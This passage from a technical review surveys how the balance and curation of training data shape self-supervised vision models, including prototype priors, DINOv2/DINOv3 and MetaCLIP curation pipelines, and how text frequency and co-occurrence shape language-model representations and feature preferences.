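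The first test used small grey photographs with a handwritten digit pasted into one corner, where the most common digit appeared about three times as often as the rarest. With a uniform prior, an image's nearest neighbours contained different digits, so the representation had lost information about the digit. The neighbours contained the same digit when the prior matched the digits' frequencies. The effect is striking, but the setup favoured it by using only ten prototypes and a λ of 100.

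On iNaturalist, with a λ of 5, the gain was much smaller. Species accuracy rose from 29.1% to 30.1% with the long-tailed prior, and to 32.1% with a prior set to the true species frequencies, which would be unknown for an unlabelled corpus. The loss from a wrong prior was far larger than these gains. When the model trained on ImageNet, which is balanced, the long-tailed prior cut its accuracy on iNaturalist species from 41.9% to 22.0%.

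Even the one-point gain may not be reliable. In *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) trained both versions on iNaturalist again and varied λ.

| λ | Uniform prior (MSN) | Long-tailed prior (PMSN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 | 41.4 |
| 5 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| 15 | 40.9 | 41.0 |

A weak uniform prior gave the best result. All six scores are more than 10 points above those in the original experiment, so other training settings matter much more than the choice of prior. In the uniform column, raising λ from 1 to 15 lowered the score by 2.7 points on the rarest species and 1.9 on the most common. This gives the theory some support, since it predicts a larger drop on rare species, but the difference is small.

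### Duplicate prototypes

Govindarajan and colleagues also found that a network can satisfy a uniform prior without dividing the images into equal-sized, distinct groups. Suppose it has 50 prototypes for the 98 dogs and two otters. If 49 prototypes are near-copies of each other and share the dogs, while the last takes the otters, every prototype receives 2% of the images. The entropy is then at its maximum, even though the prototypes only separate dogs from otters.

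Trained models contain many such copies. In one DINO model, only 804 of 65,536 prototypes were distinct, if prototypes less than about 13 degrees apart count as the same. The prototypes with the most copies also tended to be assigned the most images, as this explanation predicts. A uniform prior over prototypes is therefore weaker in practice than the k-means argument implies.

Govindarajan and colleagues trained iBOT, the method on which DINOv2 builds, on iNaturalist with an added term that pushes prototypes apart. The number of distinct prototypes rose from 1,804 to 7,895, and accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.1%, whereas it should have fallen if duplicate prototypes protect rare classes from the prior. The researchers' explanation for the gain is that a model with fewer distinct prototypes than species has to merge some species. On this account, having too few groups is a bigger problem for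 long-tailed data than having groups of equal size.

Results from more recent tests are less clear. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of keeping prototypes distinct on iNaturalist. One used the term that pushes prototypes apart, and the other learned them separately from the network by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the network's outputs. CARP, a method related to DINO, splits its prototypes into random groups.

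| Method | Unchanged | Prototypes pushed apart | Prototypes learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.3 | 49.0 | 36.2 |
| CARP | 45.9 | 45.3 | 48.9 |

Each change helped one method and hurt the other. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the failures to settings tuned for other methods or datasets. This is plausible, but it leaves the value of distinct prototypes uncertain. Any gains in accuracy came on both common and rare species (3.1 and 3.4 points, respectively, for CARP), so the benefit wasn't specific to rare classes.

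They also examined DINOv2 and found that only about 2% of its prototypes for whole images were distinct, so current methods in this family still have the problem. It is harder to judge whether the problem limits them on web-scale corpora. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that DINO averaged 60.8% over 12 tests after training on ImageNet and 57.1% after training on LAIONet, a very imbalanced set of web images. The paper attributes the gap to imbalance, but the two runs also differed in the content of the images and the number of prototypes.

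### Divide and Contrast

An earlier paper, *Divide and Contrast* (Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord, 2021), suggested that contrastive training gives poor results on web images because a random batch contains few similar images. If a model mostly has to tell dogs from landscapes, it learns little about what distinguishes one breed of dog from another. In the paper's experiments, MoCLR, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on ImageNet, but 65.1% when trained on 95 million Flickr images from YFCC100M.

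Their remedy first trains a base model on the whole corpus and uses k-means to sort the images into 5 or 10 clusters by their representations. It then trains a separate "expert" model on each cluster, so the images in a batch are more alike. Finally, a new model learns to predict the outputs of the base model and the relevant expert. With total training equal to 4,500 passes through ImageNet, this model reached 68.5%, while MoCLR reached 66.1% with slightly more training.

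This is compatible with the batch experiment, even though an expert's batches are less varied than those from the whole corpus. Even with 10 clusters, each contains millions of images on average, with far more variety than two ImageNet classes. Some similar images in a batch can help the network learn fine distinctions, but if nearly the whole batch comes from one or two classes, the network has little chance to learn what separates one class from another.

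Neither explanation accounts for the whole gap between the corpora. Tian and colleagues also trained BYOL, which neither contrasts images nor has an explicit spreading term, and it lost 9.0 points on YFCC100M, compared with 9.2 for MoCLR. The content of the images probably explains part of the gap, as in Hammoud and colleagues' comparison of the same two corpora.

Developers can also keep the loss and change the data, as Siméoni and colleagues did when they balanced their Instagram images. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) proposes adding images from outside the corpus that resemble its rare classes. Sampling existing rare images more often can lower accuracy. When Assran and colleagues did this with rare iNaturalist species, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 23.4%, probably because the model trained on fewer different photographs.

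### Robustness compared with supervised learning

Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They built balanced and long-tailed versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of images. In the most uneven version of ImageNet, the commonest class had 400 times as many images as the rarest. They then measured the relative loss from imbalance,

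Δ = (A_balanced − A_imbalanced) / A_balanced,

where A is accuracy after pretraining on each version. In every configuration, Δ was smaller for self-supervised models than for models trained with labels.

Imbalance also made little difference to accuracy in absolute terms. A model pretrained with the contrastive method MoCo v2 and then fine-tuned on photographs of birds, cars, aircraft and pets averaged 80.3% when the pretraining data were long-tailed and 80.2% when they were balanced. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe on a model trained with SimSiam scored 84.3% when five classes had 100 times as many images as the other five, and 85.8% when the classes were balanced.

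Liu and colleagues argue that labels encourage a network to learn only what separates the common classes, while self-supervised training also learns other features that happen to help with rare ones. To test this, they built images from two halves. In the five common classes, with 5,000 images each, the left half determined the label and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 picture. In the five rare classes, with 10 images each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. On the rare classes, a linear probe scored 70.1% with the representation from SimCLR, a self-supervised method, and 44.3% with the supervised one.

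This result is compatible with a uniform prior. The right halves came from all of CIFAR-10, which is balanced, so the features that SimCLR needed for the rare classes were common and evenly spread in the training images. A uniform prior doesn't push a network to drop such features. The prior should do the most harm when a rare class depends on a feature that few other images share, and the split images don't test that case.

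The comparisons also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues measured self-supervised models against supervised ones, and a method can lose less accuracy than supervised learning but still lose some. One of their two main methods, SimSiam, has no explicit spreading term, so the k-means argument doesn't apply to it. MoCo v2 contrasts each image with a large store of earlier images, so it depends less on the mix of classes in a single batch. Fine-tuning also retrains the network on the new task, so it can repair weaknesses that a probe on frozen representations would reveal.

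## How curation pipelines work and what they gain

Changing the training loss has brought only small and inconsistent gains on long-tailed data, so several developers of large vision models have changed the corpus instead. They collect billions of images from the web and train on a fraction of them. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues chose that fraction by searching for images similar to those in existing datasets. Two other methods are designed to produce an even spread of concepts, one by using captions and the other by clustering the images.

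### Retrieval from seed datasets

The DINOv2 pipeline starts by removing near-copies from the web pool. It compares image vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It links images whose similarity exceeds 0.6 and keeps one from each linked group, which reduces the pool from 1.3 billion images to 1.1 billion. A stricter pass then removes images close to any in the evaluation datasets, leaving 744 million.

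A network trained on ImageNet-22k then computes the vectors used in the search. For ImageNet-1k, the pipeline takes the 32 web images nearest to each of the 1.28 million training photographs, and these make up 41 million of the corpus's 142 million images. For ImageNet-22k and a collection of landmark photographs, it takes only four per photograph, because taking more retrieves more images that are neighbours of several photographs at once.

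Small datasets have too few images for this to yield much, so the pipeline sorts the web pool into 100,000 k-means clusters and takes 10,000 images from each cluster that contains more than three images from a seed dataset. For the 3,680 photographs in Oxford Pets, this produced 2.75 million web images, which a cap cut to 1 million. The corpus also includes a million images each for aircraft, flowers and textures, regardless of how common they are on the web. Its balance therefore depends on the researchers' choice of seeds, multipliers and caps.

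Training on the retrieved corpus instead of the same number of random web images raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, from 59.4% to 73.9%. The score for finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark rose from 54.3 to 64.6, although the seeds included Oxford landmarks.

Oquab and colleagues also trained a model on ImageNet-22k with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k removed. Accuracy on the missing categories fell from 85.9% to 85.3%, still two points above the model trained on random web images. Most of the advantage over random images therefore didn't require those exact categories, though the remaining ones include many that are closely related.

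Retrieval needs suitable seed datasets and can miss useful data that doesn't resemble them. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) argues that the method still depends on a large labelled dataset, even though it never uses the labels.

### Capping the matches for each word

In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct how OpenAI built CLIP's unpublished corpus. Their method, MetaCLIP, uses a list of 500,000 entries. About half are single words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and the rest are word pairs, Wikipedia article titles, and concepts from WordNet, a lexical database. MetaCLIP searches each caption for these entries and discards image-caption pairs without a match, which removes about half of the English pairs.

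It then counts the matches c_e for each entry e and gives the entry a selection probability

p_e = min(1, t / c_e),

where the cap t is 20,000. A pair stays if at least one of its entries selects it, which happens with probability 1 − Π(1 − p_e), taking the product over all entries in the caption. The entry "photo" has 54 million matches, so a caption that matches nothing else has about one chance in 2,700 of staying. A caption that also contains an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches always stays. The cap therefore limits how many pairs an entry selects, not how many pairs contain it. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 captions with "photo" remain, but under their own pseudo-code the number is almost certainly higher.

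The pool held 1.6 billion pairs with 5.6 billion matches. Only 16,000 entries exceeded the cap, but they accounted for about 95% of all matches, while 114,000 entries had no matches. The table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for the same small CLIP model, trained on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, in every run.

| Training data | Pairs available | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random web pairs | 1.1 billion | 54.1 |
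| English captions | 400 million | 57.4 |
| Captions that match the list | 400 million | 60.8 |
| All captions that match the list | 1.6 billion | 61.9 |
| Matching captions, balanced once before training | 400 million | 65.5 |
| Matching captions, balanced during training | 1.6 billion | 66.1 |

Balancing added 4.7 points when the number of pairs stayed at 400 million, and the balanced subset also beat the full pool, which was four times as large. Some of the gain may come from better captions, because a caption with more matches is more likely to be selected. The exact cap mattered little, as caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave 65.5% and 65.4%. Balancing during training probably worked slightly better because the model saw a wider range of the common images over time.

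The gains were uneven across subjects. Balancing raised accuracy on bird species from 50.8% to 63.4% but lowered it on car models from 77.0% to 70.7%. The same trade-off appeared with a larger pool, where raising the cap from 20,000 to 170,000 expanded the corpus from 1 billion to 2.5 billion pairs, mostly by adding pairs for common entries. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.2% on cars and fell from 71.4% to 67.8% on birds, while the average over 26 tests barely changed.

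Curation also can't supply what a pool lacks. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to DataComp, a public pool of 12.8 billion pairs, a model trained on the resulting billion pairs scored 65.4% on ImageNet, compared with 67.3% for a billion pairs from their own pool. They suspect DataComp's software had already lost good images because it collected only full web addresses, not the shortened links many sites use for their own pictures.

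### Clustering and balanced sampling

Many collections have no captions. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore group images by their vectors and sample evenly from the groups. *MarineSet* (2026), which applies the method to underwater recordings, gives the sampling rule as the integer n that minimises

|N − Σ_j min(n, s_j)|,

where N is the target number of items and s_j is the size of cluster j. Each cluster contributes n items, or all of its items if it has fewer.

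Suppose a pool has 900 photographs of dogs, 60 of otters, 30 of beavers and 10 of plungers, each in its own cluster, and the target is 120. With n = 40, the clusters contribute 40, 40, 30 and 10, for a total of 120. Sampling in proportion to size would give about 108, 7, 4 and 1. The rule never repeats an image, so it avoids the problem that Assran and colleagues had when they sampled rare species more often. But a larger target gives a less even result. With a target of 500, the three small clusters run out and dogs fill the other 400 places.

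Real clusters match concepts less neatly, because k-means tends to split large groups. If it divided the dogs into ten clusters of 90, the best n would be 9, and dogs would take 90 of the 117 places. To deal with this, Vo and colleagues run k-means again on the cluster averages. The ten dog averages lie close together, so they can join into a single higher-level cluster, and further rounds build a tree. Sampling starts at the top of the tree, so dogs as a whole get 40 places, and each of the ten smaller dog clusters gets four.

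A standard result about k-means explains why repeating the clustering helps. With many clusters, the density of the cluster averages is roughly proportional to p^(d/(d+2)), where p is the density of the data and d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a region 100 times as dense as another gets 10 times as many averages per unit of area. Clustering those averages reduces the ratio to about 3, and a third round reduces it to about 1.8. The effect is weaker in higher dimensions, and with 20 dimensions one round only reduces a ratio of 100 to about 66. The algorithm therefore also reruns each round of clustering on a limited number of points from every cluster, which flattens the distribution further.

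Vo and colleagues trained models with the DINOv2 method on raw and curated web images.

| Test | Raw | Curated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 46.9 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 54.0 | 60.5 |
| Car models | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018, species | 65.9 | 75.7 |
| Oxford landmarks, hard version | 14.3 | 32.1 |

The gain was smallest on ordinary ImageNet photographs and much larger on difficult images and fine distinctions. Results on cars improved with clustering but got worse under MetaCLIP's cap, possibly because clustering can spread the sample over different kinds of car, while the cap only limits how many pictures are selected for each word.

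To support their case for balance, Vo and colleagues also resampled ImageNet so that class sizes followed a power law, with exponents of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 79.0%, 74.2% and 57.0%. The drop to 57.0% is far larger than the small losses Liu and colleagues measured, but it reflects lost variety as well as imbalance. With an exponent of 2, about 61% of the images would belong to one class, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs of any class, so the corpus must have contained many repeats and far fewer distinct images.

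### The DINOv3 mixture

Siméoni and colleagues used both clustering and retrieval for DINOv3. They represented about 17 billion Instagram images as DINOv2 vectors and grouped them into five levels of clusters, with 200 million clusters at the lowest level, then 8 million, 800,000, 100,000 and 25,000. Balanced sampling kept 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool. They added images retrieved for their resemblance to selected seed datasets, as well as complete public datasets, including ImageNet. They trained separate models on the raw pool, the clustered images, the retrieved images and the full mixture.

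| Training data | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Clustering alone slightly lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, but it raised the Paris score by almost 22 points. Retrieval helped more on ImageNet and on species recognition, which ImageNet-22k covers well. It barely helped on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. These results are roughly what we would expect if retrieval mainly improves a model on images similar to its seeds, while clustering improves it more broadly.

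The mixture scored highest on every test, though its advantage on ImageNet is unsurprising because it included ImageNet's own training images. The runs lasted only 200,000 steps, compared with a million for the final model. At the main run's batch size, that amounts to about 820 million images, or 5% of the raw pool and half of the clustered subset. The comparison therefore can't show whether curation helps as much once a model has gone through its whole corpus several times.

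Meta's researchers also reported a gain of 1.4 points from curating the video used to train V-JEPA 2 (2025), a model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden regions. This gain is about as large as the changes in DINOv3's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, and much smaller than the changes in its results on species or landmarks.

### Pixio and the case for less curation

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*) share Fan and colleagues' concern that DINOv2's corpus resembles its tests, and they raise the same concern about DINOv3. They argue that building a corpus around known benchmarks produces good scores now but could leave a model fragile on other kinds of data.

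Yang and colleagues' model, Pixio, is a masked autoencoder with a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks and extra vectors that describe the whole image. It trains on 2 billion web images collected by the MetaCLIP method. To select images, they first trained a version of Pixio on the raw collection and recorded its reconstruction error, or loss, on each image. They then drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each image and kept the image if its loss was at least that number, so an image with a loss of 0.2 had a 20% chance of staying. This removes many product photographs, whose plain backgrounds are easy to predict. It tends to keep pages of text, which are hard to reconstruct, so a separate filter removes images with little variety of colour.

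The effect of this selection appears in the last two rows of the table. Every model saw about 5 billion examples.

| Training data | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Error in indoor depth (lower is better) | Outlines, ADE20K | Outlines, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 | 80.7 |
| 2 billion web images, raw | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
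| 2 billion web images, selected | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 | 80.2 |

Selection improved all four scores, and the web images then gave the best results on depth and ADE20K. On ImageNet classification, they still scored almost 18 points below the ImageNet-1k training images. Yang and colleagues give that test less weight because they consider classification better suited to models trained with language.

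With the image network frozen, Pixio also outperformed a somewhat larger DINOv3 model at estimating indoor depth (an error of 0.268 versus 0.320) and on a set of robot-control tasks (an average score of 78.4 versus 75.3). It did worse than DINOv3 when both models learned depth from computer-generated scenes and were then tested on real street scenes from KITTI. The researchers attribute this to the roughly one million street photographs in DINOv2's training data, which fits their view that added datasets help most on tests that resemble them.

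However, the comparison doesn't show that benchmark-centred curation makes models fragile. Pixio also beat DINOv3 on datasets that had served as seeds for DINOv2, including NYU Depth and KITTI (when the depth estimator had trained on KITTI's own street scenes). Results were mixed on satellite images, which are further from the seeds. Pixio outlined types of land better than DINOv3 with a linear classifier (53.9 against 52.7) but slightly worse with a more complex one (54.7 against 55.3). The two models also have different training objectives, and Pixio's objective of predicting pixels may suit depth estimation better.

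Pixio's selection also favors some tasks over others. It removes text-heavy images, the kind from which Fan and colleagues' models learned to read charts and documents. A developer who wanted a model for paperwork would have to select for those images instead.

### What counts as similar

Clustering can only balance concepts that the vectors distinguish. If the old model gave otters and beavers nearly the same vectors, the 60 otters and 30 beavers in the earlier example would form one cluster of 90. The best n would then be 55, and the sample would contain about 37 otters and 18 beavers instead of 40 and 30. A concept that the old model doesn't separate from similar ones may therefore stay rare in the new model's corpus.

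DINOv3's curation pipeline clusters images by the similarity of their DINOv2 embeddings, and a network trained on ImageNet-22k selected most of DINOv2's training images. The categories people chose for ImageNet can therefore still influence which Instagram pictures end up in different clusters, even though the clustering uses no labels.

This matters more for images that look nothing like web photographs. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) applies the method to 3.2 million images of ice crystals, grouping them at four levels into 50,000, 5,000, 1,000 and 200 clusters. The vectors came from a model trained on the same crystal images, so the grouping didn't depend on features learned from everyday objects. But that model had learned from the uneven collection, and if it failed to separate a rare crystal shape from a common one, the clusters would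 mix them too.

### Satellite images, tissue slides and scans

Satellite images provide the clearest evidence that the gains extend beyond web photographs. Vo and colleagues used them to predict the height of tree canopies and measured R², the share of the variation in height that a model accounts for. Curation raised R² on all four test sets, from 0.54 to 0.64, 0.34 to 0.53, 0.76 to 0.79 and 0.41 to 0.47. Curation also helped language models, though by less on most tests. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 40.1% on a set of difficult school science questions, and from 51.9% to 53.1% on choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

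Balance can be hard to achieve in pathology data. In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, Chen and colleagues (2025) grouped small patches of tissue slides into four-level trees of clusters. The collection was so uneven that any subset larger than 1% of it remained significantly imbalanced, because the smallest top-level clusters ran out of patches.

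They also found that balancing one level of the tree left another almost as uneven as possible. Suppose one type of tissue contains nine subtypes and another contains only one. Sampling the two types equally gives the lone subtype nine times as many patches as each of the others, while sampling the subtypes equally gives the first type nine times as many patches as the second. Curators therefore have to choose the level at which to balance a corpus.

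Developers can cap the number of examples per category directly when images or recordings come with reliable records. *MicroCLIP* (2026) adapts MetaCLIP's rule to microscope images, with a cap of 5,000 for each combination of cell structure and cell line. *MarineSet* selects recordings using ship-tracking data where it is available and clusters the rest. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) concludes that the patch-based method used for pathology slides doesn't carry over directly to radiology scans. Slides divide naturally into patches, but a radiology scan is a continuous three-dimensional volume, and its written report describes the volume as a whole.

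## How text data shape what a language model encodes and prefers

Balancing an image corpus requires identifying which images show the same concept. In text, many concepts have names that software can count, so researchers can compare how often a fact appears in the training data with how the model represents it. They have also varied the amount and kind of text to find out which features a model encodes, and which of those it relies on when more than one would work.

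### Frequency and linear representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the", one of its middle layers holds a vector s for Miles Davis. The later layers turn s into a final vector o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". These layers are not linear, but for some relations a single matrix W and a single vector b come close to reproducing their combined effect:

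o ≈ Ws + b.

The relation between a musician and their instrument has a linear representation, meaning that the same matrix W and vector b map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

To estimate W, Merullo and colleagues measured how o responds to small changes in s for eight examples of a relation and averaged the results. They tested the formula for faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the formula and the full model predict the same word. Causality measures whether the formula can be used to control the model. The researchers work backwards through W to find the change in s that should switch the prediction from "trumpet" to "guitar", then make that change inside the model and check whether it predicts "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because early in training a model often predicts the same word for every subject, which a formula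 can easily match.

The developers of OLMo, a family of open language models, released what others need to reconstruct the training text in its original order. This let Merullo and colleagues count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same stretch of text at eight points in training, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens (word fragments). For a third model, GPT-J, they counted over the whole corpus. The analysis covered 24 relations.

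Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Above a certain number of co-occurrences, average causality exceeded 0.9, which the researchers count as nearly perfectly linear. According to the paper's abstract, this threshold is about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this. The thresholds are also averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they don't show how often a model must see any single fact.

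A model can learn facts without representing them with a single linear rule. The names of stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. Frequency therefore seems to affect how a model stores facts as well as how many it learns.

These results do not prove that frequency causes linear representations. Merullo and colleagues could not afford to pretrain further models on altered corpora, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. They could rule out the alternative that linear representations simply come with longer training. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens, only 2% of the way through OLMo-7B's training, were already very likely to have linear representations. For eight commonsense relations,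 such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation with frequency was only 0.42. Counting may work less well for these relations, because a text can teach a model what a historian does without using the exact phrase the researchers searched for.

Term frequency can also be estimated from a model's representations. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how often a term appears in OLMo's corpus from how linearly the model represents its relation, then applied it to GPT-J. It estimated the frequency of an object within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression that used the model's probabilities and accuracy. Outsiders might use this method to learn about an unpublished corpus, but single estimates can be far off. The estimate for Princess Diana was too low by a factor of 4.6 when the subject was Prince William and 207 when it was Prince Harry.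 Frequency may similarly affect how distinctly a model represents unwanted content such as toxicity.

### Deriving geometry from word counts

Theory can explain why counts shape vectors, at least in simpler models. Word embeddings give every word one fixed vector, whatever its context, and methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from which words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes that such vectors form. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear in the same short window of text. The theory uses the matrix

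M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry of M is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less often. It is close to the pointwise mutual information, log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)). Some of the same researchers showed earlier that the learned vectors consist of the main eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

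Suppose, for example, that the name of a month appears near another mention of itself three times as often as chance would predict, near the name of a month three months away as often as chance would predict, and near the name of a month six months away a third as often as chance would predict. The formula turns these ratios of 3, 1 and 1/3 into 1, 0 and −1.

| M | January | April | July | October |
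|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| July | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has two eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 2, (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, and two with an eigenvalue of 0. Multiplying the first two by √2 gives each month two coordinates: January (1, 0), April (0, 1), July (−1, 0) and October (0, −1). The months lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only counts.

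The circle appears because the entries depend only on how far apart two months are, not on which months they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. They prove that any such pattern on a repeating scale produces coordinates that rise and fall as waves. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, which fits the real counts well, the wave that repeats n times a year has an amplitude proportional to

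√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. With σ = 1, the twice-yearly wave is about half as large as the yearly one, and later waves are smaller still. The circle therefore dominates, and the other waves add ripples to it.

Historical years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve. The vectors for US states vary gradually across the map, because neighbouring states tend to appear together in text. These patterns help explain an older finding that a linear probe can recover a year, or a city's latitude and longitude, from a language model's activations. The theory predicts that the probe's squared error for years falls roughly as 1/r, where r is the number of principal components it uses, and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched this prediction.

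The shape also depends on how the months co-occur with other words. Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia and removed those between two months. The months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is also a common verb). Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words were not.

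This makes the frequency thresholds harder to interpret, because subjects and objects that often appear together probably also share many neighbouring words. Merullo and colleagues' counts may partly reflect that overlap. It also suggests that deleting every sentence in which two words appear together from the training data may not remove the relation between them from a model.

The proofs cover only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in text-embedding models and large language models, but those models also adjust their vectors to context. When it is clear from the prompt that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses the training objective that large language models use and also finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training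 data's statistics.

### How many words different abilities need

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by predicting hidden words. Twelve had trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, and the original RoBERTa had trained on about 30 billion words. The team tested the frozen representations with probes and fine-tuned the models on tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs like those in Zorro.

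| Ability | Test | When most of the improvement came |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, such as parts of speech | Probe | By about 10 million words |
| Meaning, such as who did what to whom | Probe | By about 100 million words |
| Judging which sentence is grammatical | BLiMP | Between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Using common sense to interpret pronouns | Probe | Between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
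| Answering questions and drawing inferences | SuperGLUE | Mostly after 1 billion words |

On BLiMP, the models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and increasing the training data to 30 billion words added only 6 points. The models learned agreement between subjects and verbs from about 10 million words. They needed more data to learn questions in which the question word is far from its verb. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement appears in nearly every sentence and usually links nearby words, while such questions are rarer. Even the original RoBERTa never reliably learned some distinctions, such as the one between "nobody ate more than two cookies", which is acceptable, and "nobody ate at least two cookies", which is odd.

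The results for SuperGLUE may overstate how much unrepeated text a model needs. The original RoBERTa also trained on news and web pages, so the last increase in data changed the kind of text as well as the amount. Zhang and colleagues also cite a contrary result for T5, a language model from Google. With a fixed number of training steps, T5 performed similarly on about 500 million words repeated many times and on 34 billion words. The smaller RoBERTa models, however, stopped training early. Some of the apparent benefit of billions of words may therefore come from longer training, a problem that also affects comparisons of image corpora.

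Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why SuperGLUE scores lag so far behind probe results. The tasks may need common-sense knowledge that rarely appears in text. Alternatively, a model may already encode the relevant grammar but fail to use it when it learns a new task.

### Encoding a feature and relying on it

An experiment with the same smaller models and the original RoBERTa supports the second explanation. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a set of tests called MSGS, in which a model learns to sort sentences into two classes. During fine-tuning, a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predict the class perfectly. In the test sentences, the two features predict different classes, so the model's answers show which feature it learned to use.

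In one of the 20 tasks, the grammatical feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the".

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, class 1 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training, class 0 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
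| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

A model that learned the grammatical feature puts the first test sentence in class 1 and the second in class 0, while a model that learned to look for "the" does the reverse. Every training sentence contains an "-ing" verb somewhere, so a model has to find the main verb and can't succeed just by looking for an "-ing" verb. It also can't succeed by recognising a template, because the test sentences have a different structure from the training sentences.

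Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical labels. A score of 1 means the model consistently used the grammatical feature, and −1 means it consistently used the surface feature. They also fine-tuned each model on single features without ambiguity, to check that it could learn them. Even models pretrained on 1 million words passed most of these checks, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the four grammatical features poorly. The researchers excluded the results affected by such failures.

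To measure how strong a preference was, they replaced up to 1% of the ambiguous training sentences with sentences whose labels matched only the grammatical feature.

| Words of pretraining | Preference with only ambiguous training sentences | Share of clear examples at which the grammatical feature took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
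| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, often grammatical | Partly, without any clear examples |

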